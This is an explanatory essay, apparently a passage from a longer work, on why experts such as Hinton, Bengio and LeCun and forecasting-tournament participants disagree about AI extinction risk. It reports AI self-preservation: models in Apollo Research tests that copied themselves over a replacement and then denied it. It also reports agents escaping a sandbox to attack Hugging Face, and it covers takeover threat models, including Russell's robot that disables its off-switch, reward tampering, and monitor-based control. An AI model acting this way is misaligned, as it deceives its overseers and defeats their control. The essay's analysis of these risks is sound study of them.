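Surveys mix people with very different backgrounds, so some of the disagreement they find may come from differences in skill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are easier to compare because their technical standing is roughly equal. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Their backgrounds also overlap, since LeCun did postdoctoral research with Hinton in Toronto and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. Yet Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes LeCun as the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI.

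### Hinton on minds that can be copied

Hinton starts from the ability of digital computers to share knowledge much more efficiently than brains can. A person's knowledge is stored in the connections of one brain and dies with it, whereas engineers can exactly copy the numbers that store a neural network's knowledge onto thousands of machines. Each copy can process different text and calculate how its numbers should change, and averaging those changes gives every copy what all of them have learned. People have to pass on knowledge by talking, at perhaps a hundred bits a sentence. Hinton thinks this helps explain why a chatbot with about a trillion connections can hold far more facts than a person, whose brain has about a hundred trillion.

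The rest of his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Digital systems will probably become more intelligent than people.
2. Having more control helps with almost any goal, so a system that is good at reaching goals will tend to seek control.
3. People can't reliably restrain something much more intelligent than they are.
4. So such a system may take over, unless its designers have made it care about people.

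To support step 3, Hinton says a system would not need a body. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes him saying it could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people". He therefore wants researchers to work out how to design AI that "won't want to" harm us. In 2025 he suggested giving it something like maternal instincts, though nobody knows how to build them. His reason was that a baby controlling its mother is the only case he can think of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

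On 9 September 2026, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether there was a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic the day before, had put the risk that high. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, Hinton replied that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. He also said it would be very foolish to assume 1 per cent. It is hard to see how he can rule out 1 per cent if nobody can estimate it.

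In 2024 Hinton said that he personally put the risk above 50 per cent, but quoted a lower figure because other people think the risk is lower. His public estimate therefore gives some weight to the views of people who disagree with him.

### Bengio on agency

Bengio worries most about agency, the ability to pursue goals by acting in the world instead of only answering questions. Companies train AI to act because agents can do more paid work than chatbots. Much of this training rewards the system for success. In a 2023 essay on how rogue AIs might arise, Bengio pointed out that a capable enough system could get more reward by seizing control of the reward mechanism than by doing its task. It would then have a reason to stop people from taking the mechanism back.

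He often cites experiments as early signs of this. In late 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research gave several models a goal, told them to pursue it at all costs, and left a note in their files saying that a new model would soon replace them. In some runs, a model tried to copy itself over its replacement and then denied doing so. The instruction makes this weaker evidence about ordinary use, but it still shows that a model can treat its own survival as a means to a goal without anyone telling it to.

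In March 2026 Bengio told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He proposes a system without goals, which he calls Scientist AI. It would build theories of how the world works and give probabilities for answers, but would not act. Engineers could use it to check an agent. Before each action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was above a set limit. The check would depend on the accuracy of the estimate, and nobody has yet shown that it works for an agent more capable than people. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI.

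### LeCun on language models and guardrails

LeCun thinks language models lack something essential, and he supports this by comparing the text they train on with what a child sees. A large model in 2024 trained on about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words), or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly fifty times as much as the model. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world.

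The calculation measures the amount of data but not how much can be learned from it. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, while a sentence from a textbook may summarise years of work. LeCun replies that repetition is useful because a learner can discover regularities in it. But people who are blind from birth get none of this visual data and reason as well as anyone else. So the calculation is better evidence that learning from text alone is inefficient than that it can't lead to general intelligence.

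LeCun is less worried about power-seeking because he thinks the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* summarises this argument and the design he prefers, which he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would contain a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of each possible action. It would score those results against its task and its designers' built-in guardrails, then take the actions with the best score. A language model answers by producing one likely word after another, and users can sometimes prompt it to act against its training. LeCun expects that users could not get an objective-driven system to bypass its guardrails, because it could only choose actions that satisfied them.

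LeCun's planned machines would therefore have goals, which puts him closer to Hinton than the usual contrast between them suggests. He and Bengio both want to replace today's models with systems built around a model of the world, but LeCun would let those systems act and Bengio would not.

### What changed two minds

Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds in early 2023, first about how fast AI was advancing. Hinton gave two reasons that spring. His research at Google on low-power analogue hardware had made him notice how much digital systems gain from sharing what they learn, and Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had treated as a sign of real understanding. He left Google that May. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) quotes him saying that he once thought catastrophe might be possible in 30 to 50 years, then in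 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or less.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had a similar effect on Bengio. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. In July he told the US Senate that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. He later wrote that he had known the arguments about danger for years but had not taken them to heart, partly because it is painful to think that one's own work might do great harm.

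A model that can explain jokes is good evidence that AI is advancing faster than expected, but much weaker evidence that a more advanced AI would seek control. Hinton and Bengio seem to have already accepted that machines smarter than people could be dangerous, and then stopped believing there was plenty of time to prepare. LeCun saw the same models, but in March 2024 he still expected human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much longer.

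### What language models were never going to do

LeCun has made specific, testable claims about language models, and he was wrong about how much physical knowledge they can learn from text. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, even if the model was "GPT-5000", because no text contains that information. Within about a year, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, answered the question correctly. Later models also answer variants that nobody had written down, which they couldn't have copied from a transcript of the interview.

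In 2023 he offered a mathematical reason why language models could not be reliable. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere from which it can't recover. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about one in 22,000. LeCun said that only a major redesign could fix this.

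The formula is right if errors are independent and permanent, but they often aren't. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, often correcting mistakes along the way. In these models, longer answers have tended to be more accurate on hard problems, the opposite of what the formula predicts. The high Putnam score that DeepSeek reported in 2025 would be practically impossible if models couldn't correct their errors.

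LeCun also said in 2023 that language models can't plan. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University tested this with puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of them. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98 per cent. It solved only 53 per cent when the researchers replaced the ordinary words with meaningless ones, and 24 per cent of larger puzzles that needed 20 to 40 steps. So LeCun had identified a real weakness but overstated it.

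A defender of LeCun can say that reasoning models are no longer the systems he was criticising, because developers add a stage of training in which the model tries many problems and is rewarded for correct answers. This defence keeps his prediction about plain language models from being refuted, but it also makes the prediction less important, because developers added to the language model rather than replacing it. His claim that there is "no way in hell" that scaling up language models will produce human-level intelligence will be just as hard to score.

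In October 2026, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). This is a large exception. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so people can accept his description and still fear that AI will soon improve itself. His claims about the physical world have held up better. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, and no machine learns to drive with so little practice.

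### Disagreements about fact, proof and control

The three men disagree about what present methods can achieve, which is a question of fact. Mint puts Hinton and LeCun in opposing camps and suggests that the camps start from different definitions of intelligence. That difference may explain some of the argument over whether language models understand anything, but it matters less to the argument over danger. A system that could break into power stations and persuade people to help it would be dangerous whether or not it met LeCun's definition of intelligence.

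Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree less about present systems than their interviews suggest. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, found that deployed systems cannot take control of humanity, and LeCun said much the same in Seoul.

They also disagree about which side has to prove its case. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI. In September 2026 he said Hinton's numbers were "not grounded on science", according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Hinton replied that he was not making a specific prediction. He said nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him adding that after an AI takeover "you don't get a second chance".

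Hinton's bus comparison assumes the 10 per cent risk that his critics reject. It also leaves out what people lose by staying off the bus, which is little for a passenger but may be a lot for people with diseases that AI could help to cure. Hinton's stronger point is that his critics can't calculate the risk either. He thinks that if nobody knows the probability and the loss would be permanent, the builders should have to show that their systems are safe.

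LeCun thinks this is impossible, because nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work. He likes to compare AI with jet engines, which engineers made reliable by building and improving them. In Seoul, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. He also said that progress will be gradual, so no all-powerful AI will suddenly appear. His view depends on gradual progress, because engineers must survive accidents to learn from them.

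Hinton partly agrees that smaller accidents will come first. In November 2026 he predicted an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl by the end of 2027. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* gives his examples: an attack that causes a massive power cut or an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. He thinks people could recover from such an event and would then take the danger seriously. Unlike his estimate for extinction, this forecast has a deadline, so it can be checked.

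The disagreement about control is older than ChatGPT. In 2019 LeCun argued online with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that predicted Kasparov's defeat. Russell imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If success is worth 1 and a person will switch the robot off with probability p, the robot can expect a reward of 1 − p by leaving the person alone and 1 by disabling the person first. The robot therefore does best by disabling the person whenever p is above zero, although it has no survival instinct and no wish to dominate.

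LeCun answered that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would be stupid enough to give it that goal without safeguards. One such safeguard is a penalty c for disabling a person. The robot then gains from doing it only when c is less than p, so a penalty of 1 is always enough. But the penalty covers only the kinds of interference that the designers thought of, and the robot might instead lock the door or persuade the person to leave. LeCun and the other two disagree here mainly about whether guardrails can cover what a much more capable system might find. Bengio, who was also in the 2019 discussion, asked LeCun what he made of Russell's point.

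LeCun's and Hinton's reactions to the July 2026 attack on the website Hugging Face reflect this disagreement. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers test software. Hinton saw the attack as something that used to belong to science fiction.

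LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented this attack. But OpenAI had not asked the agents to attack another company. If they did it to complete their assigned task, they behaved like Russell's robot, and LeCun's explanation describes the danger Russell warned about. LeCun's explanation also supports a proposal that Hinton and Bengio signed in October with hundreds of other scientists. According to Constantin, the signatories want a global organisation to decide how securely developers must confine models capable of hacking, and to keep a register of escapes.

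### Field's survey

The laureates are only three people, and their reasons may be unusual. Field (2025) surveyed a wider group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety.

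Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety concepts included scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and instrumental convergence, the idea behind step 2 of Hinton's argument. Respondents then rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage that Field assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

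Their answers fell into two clusters:

| | AI as a controllable tool | AI as an uncontrollable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs |
| Risk | Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Control or caution | People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | Developers should be cautious about deploying AI |
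| Safety concepts | Less familiar | More familiar |

These clusters are tendencies, not two separate groups of people. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. LeCun doesn't fit either cluster well, since he wants to build machines with goals and expects people to control them.

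Only 21 per cent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. People who knew the safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were also more likely to disagree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer.

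Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers he surveyed came from an AI safety fellowship, which also funded the survey. They had studied the concepts because they chose to work on the problem.

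A rough calculation shows how much a few such people could matter. Field's percentages fit about 86 respondents, 20 of whom knew scalable oversight well. Of those 20, 15 per cent, or three people, agreed with the off-switch statement. His averages for safety researchers fit a group of only seven, and their average on that statement is too low for any of them to have agreed with it. If all seven were among the 20, leaving them out would raise the share who agreed to three of 13, or 23 per cent. The gap between people who knew the concept and people who didn't would then shrink from 26 percentage points to 18. But with only 13 people left, a single different answer would change the remaining gap by about eight points.

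The randomly assigned readings give better evidence about cause, because prior worry didn't affect who read what. Three of the four passages warned about dangerous technology, including one by Russell on keeping AI under human control. The fourth was an ordinary news article for comparison. None changed people's beliefs by a clearly measurable amount. This is only weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because the passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people, split among the four passages, continued past the reading. To settle the question, someone would have to give randomly chosen researchers a full course on AI safety and question them again months later.

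The laureates' histories are also evidence against the ignorance explanation. By 2019, LeCun had debated instrumental convergence with one of its best-known defenders and rejected it. Bengio had known the arguments for years, but they didn't worry him until a new model changed his mind. In Field's data, safety researchers were much more likely than academics to think that existing methods can produce AGI, so part of the disagreement about danger may be a disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

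### Employers, companies and temperament

All three have had something to gain from their views. LeCun spent twelve years at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded to build world models. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* notes that he expects world models to replace language models, so he competes with the companies he criticises. Bengio's LawZero would find it harder to raise money if people stopped worrying about AI. Google bought Hinton's company, DNNresearch, for $44 million in 2012, according to Fakti.bg's *Geoffrey Hinton*, and employed him for the next ten years.

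One way to test whether an interest produced a belief is to ask which came first. LeCun was already dismissing the fear of domination in 2019, and he criticised language models while Meta was spending heavily on its own. Bengio founded LawZero two years after he became worried. Hinton's warnings could only hurt the business that had made him rich, and he has said he left Google so that he could speak freely. But he was 75 and also said it was time to retire, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger man would have. In all three cases, the present interest seems to have come too late to cause the belief, though it may make the belief harder to give up.

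Concern for reputation could push a researcher either to warn about AI or to dismiss the warnings. iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* reports that Hinton told the makers of a documentary that his standing has made him a spokesman and that he has to risk all of it on this issue. Giving warnings and being the famous sceptic both bring attention. LeCun would lose face if he now agreed with people he has called deluded.

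LeCun and Hinton both attribute opponents' claims to commercial interest. Hinton answered Huang partly by pointing to Nvidia's commercial interest in rapid AI development, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). LeCun says that AI companies spread alarm to win regulations that would burden smaller rivals and open models. But he also told Forlini that the alarm is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and Perfil reports that he called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, deluded but honest. If Amodei is honest, he may still profit from his fears, but the profit is a poor explanation of why he holds them.

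Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer under whom Bengio did postdoctoral work, blames worry about AI on youth and surroundings. In an interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he describes the worried staff of AI companies as naive 25-year-olds, many of them not really engineers, who talk about science fiction together. He offers no data. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher quoted by IBTimes Australia, has the opposite impression, that more senior employees are more concerned. Jordan's description doesn't fit Hinton, who is 78, or Bengio, who has run a large research institute.

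LeCun's talk of "paranoia" among people who work on AI safety has no better support, since nobody has published a comparison of the temperaments of worried and unworried researchers. Temperament might explain why the same models alarmed Hinton and Bengio and not LeCun, but it can't by itself explain why the two became alarmed in 2023, because they presumably had the same temperaments in 2022.

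## Experts and superforecasters in structured debate, 2022 to 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Philip Tetlock continues his research, has run two tests of whether argument changes minds, both much longer than Field's. Each time, it paid people who disagreed about AI to argue with each other for weeks or months, and measured how much their probability estimates changed.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

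The first test ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They forecast the dangers of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The experts came from these fields and included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study threats to humanity's survival.

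The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They discussed them in teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts.
3. They joined new teams that mixed the two.
4. Each team read another team's forecasts and reasons.

FRI offered money for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked for decades, so on the distant questions participants could also earn credit by predicting what the others would say. This gave them a reason to study the other side's views but not to adopt them.

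These were the median forecasts for AI by 2100, where a catastrophe means the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, in the hope that the two groups would converge. But neither group changed the other's views much, and after months of argument the median AI expert still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did.

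The experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about the near future. For example, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035.

### Which group saw the benchmarks coming

An AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, earlier than either group expected. By then, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and FRI scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had put on the results AI systems went on to achieve:

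| Test | Content | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. All four results stem from the same improvement in language models, so they are far from independent. It is safer to treat them as something like one surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps three to one, than to multiply the four ratios as if they were independent, which would give about 65 to 1.

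The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had predicted about thirty times as much, and the experts sixty times. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect general optimism about new technology, not only knowledge of it.

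Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant didn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Such rules do well when many questions concern unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

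The correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks was close to zero for every risk, so accuracy did not show whose long-term views to trust, which FRI had hoped to learn. This is weaker evidence about AI than it sounds, because the accuracy score also covers topics such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Someone who understood AI unusually well could have lost that advantage on the other questions.

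More questions have deadlines in 2030. For one, the experts gave a 9 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1 per cent.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubted that even a clever person could understand it in a couple of months while also answering questions about a dozen other topics.

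FRI tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how FRI chose the 22 participants. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the 2022 tournament and had given good reasons. FRI found the eleven concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through a wider search among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. It expected each of them to put the risk above 10 per cent.

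They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below a trillion dollars a year, for a million years.

The sceptics began by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky that argues for taking advanced AI very seriously. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarise each other's position and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

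Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate wasn't the main cause of these small changes. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two sides failed to agree. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists closely matched the ones the other side had written for itself. This resembles the Imitation Game that grew out of Collins's work, except that no judge tried to tell the real sceptics from the people summarising their arguments. But a participant can repeat an argument accurately without feeling its force, as Bengio said he did for years.

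### Finding and scoring a crux

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that would happen or fail to happen by 2030. FRI turned 33 into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four others. For every question, participants gave the probability of the event, written P(C), and their risk of catastrophe if it happened, P(U|C). Their risk if it did not happen follows from these and their overall estimate, P(U), because

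P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U|not C)

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and thinks there is a 35 per cent chance of an event that would raise her estimate to 28 per cent. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 15.7 per cent if the event doesn't happen.

A good crux for Alice is one whose answer she expects to remove much of her uncertainty. For a probability p, uncertainty is

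H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is greatest at 50 per cent and zero at 0 and 100. The value of information is her present uncertainty minus the uncertainty she can expect to have afterwards:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + (1 − P(C)) × H(P(U|not C))]

Alice's crux removes about 2 per cent of her uncertainty, about as much as the best near-term cruxes removed for the median concerned participant. The measure uses logarithms, so a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent counts for more than it would on a plain scale. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think such a move often matters more than one from 15 to 18 per cent.

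A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer together two people should expect to be once they know the answer. The best crux on this score was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do three things in the wild: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. FRI compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, and the pair with the median score on this crux gave these figures (the names are aliases):

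| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To weigh the last two rows, FRI needs a single probability that the testers find the abilities. It takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 22.2 per cent. The expected gap is then

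0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

so the crux should close the gap by about one point in 22.7, or 4.6 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues get 5.35 per cent because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

If the testers do find the abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael widens. The two are expected to converge only because they will probably learn that the models lack these abilities, which would reassure Yael. Yael herself puts the chance that the testers find the abilities at 31.5 per cent. At that probability, her future estimate averages 22.9 per cent, the same as her estimate today, because if she expected to lower it later, she should lower it now. If the score used her probability instead of the compromise probability, the gap would not be expected to close at all, and with Blake's it would close by 1.8 points. The score therefore depends heavily on how much the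 two disagree about the event itself.

Blake is also not typical of the sceptics. The median sceptic gave the event a 1 per cent chance, but would raise their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 per cent chance, but that group disagreed about what it would mean. Some thought such abilities would show that dangerous AI was close, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the abilities in time.

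Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single near-term crux could explain about 5 to 10 per cent of the disagreement. The combined effect of the cruxes is unknown because FRI never asked for forecasts that assumed several answers at once. Adding up the separate shares would count some evidence twice. For example, if models can copy themselves, they are also more likely to write better AI software. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement would remain even if all the questions they asked about were answered. That seems likely given how small the individual effects are, but they did not measure it.

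Some popular topics did not work as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate at all on learning that the American economy had grown by 4 per cent a year, that AI had written published review articles and best-selling apps, or that the US government required tests before a model's release. Both groups would change their minds most on hearing that people like themselves had done so, meaning well-known alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics.

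Resolving a crux can also widen a disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant with an estimate of 30 per cent, would halve it if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, and would otherwise raise it to 33.8 per cent. Claire, a sceptic with an estimate of one in a billion, would not change it either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, so the answer would probably leave Riley and Claire about 3.8 percentage points further apart.

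### The far future and the starting point

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

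Several sceptics gave reasons for expecting a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might need people for a long time, as the hardest parts of driving have, and robots might lag far behind software. People might also decide not to use a powerful system, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, while the concerned group gave 4 per cent.

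The groups came closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the human population or making people's lives very miserable:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows are medians, so the sceptics' first three don't add up to the fourth. The last row can suggest more agreement than there was, because extinction makes up much more of the concerned group's total before 2100, and nobody has any record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. Still, many of the sceptics were clearly pessimistic about the outcome and expected the harm to come later.

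Participants also disagreed about what an advanced AI would want. Blake argued that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, so an AI with no interest in us would have little reason to exterminate us. The concerned participants replied that when humans spread across the world, large mammals died out on most continents, and this didn't require anyone to want them gone.

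Each side chose a starting comparison that made its conclusion look normal. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from what tends to happen to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

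A concerned participant, Teshi, noticed that much of the difference in estimates depends on which outcome a forecaster treats as the default. Sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong before humanity dies out, then multiply their probabilities. With five independent steps at 50 per cent each, the risk is about 3 per cent. Worried people list the things that must go right, and with five of those at 50 per cent each, the chance of survival is about 3 per cent. Multiplying is correct in both cases, so the dispute is about which outcome to assume when nobody has shown anything either way.

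Whoever denies the default then bears the burden of proof, much as in the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see a system do something dangerous, while the concerned group gave more weight to theory. For example, if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed in principle on a solution, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 2 per cent, but the median sceptic's would not change.

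FRI doesn't know why people prefer one kind of reasoning over another. Its staff noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. These impressions cover only 22 people and don't measure personality.

### Choosing the participants

For the second study, FRI picked people who disagreed, because it wanted to explain their disagreement. Their medians therefore don't represent what experts in general believe. The selection also made agreement less likely. The sceptics had already spent months in the 2022 tournament hearing the case for concern, and anyone it had persuaded was no longer below 1 per cent and could not be chosen.

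The concerned group came largely through one foundation and its social circle. A different set of worried researchers might have argued differently or been easier to persuade. The sceptics also did the extra reading, so the project was a better test of whether the case for concern could change sceptics' minds than of the reverse.

Critics of the 2022 tournament thought its participants knew too little about AI. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although FRI says its experts included well-published AI researchers. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who estimated a much higher risk, had deeper technical knowledge and had thought about the question for longer. The superforecasters forecast the AI benchmarks poorly, which supports the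 criticism. Some of them admitted the problem, including Blake, who wrote that a question about the price of computing was completely outside his or her expertise.

FRI can reply that the sceptics in the second study had about 80 hours and direct access to specialists, but their median forecast hardly moved. This is good evidence against the idea that hearing the arguments would be enough to change their minds, though it doesn't show what they would have thought after several years of working on AI.

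Another possibility is that eight weeks of discussion is the wrong way to change people's minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and the rest said it was complicated. In science, these collaborations usually produce new data from an experiment that both sides helped to design. FRI's participants mainly had each other's opinions, and several of them changed their views because of an event outside the project.

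### Scoring very small risks

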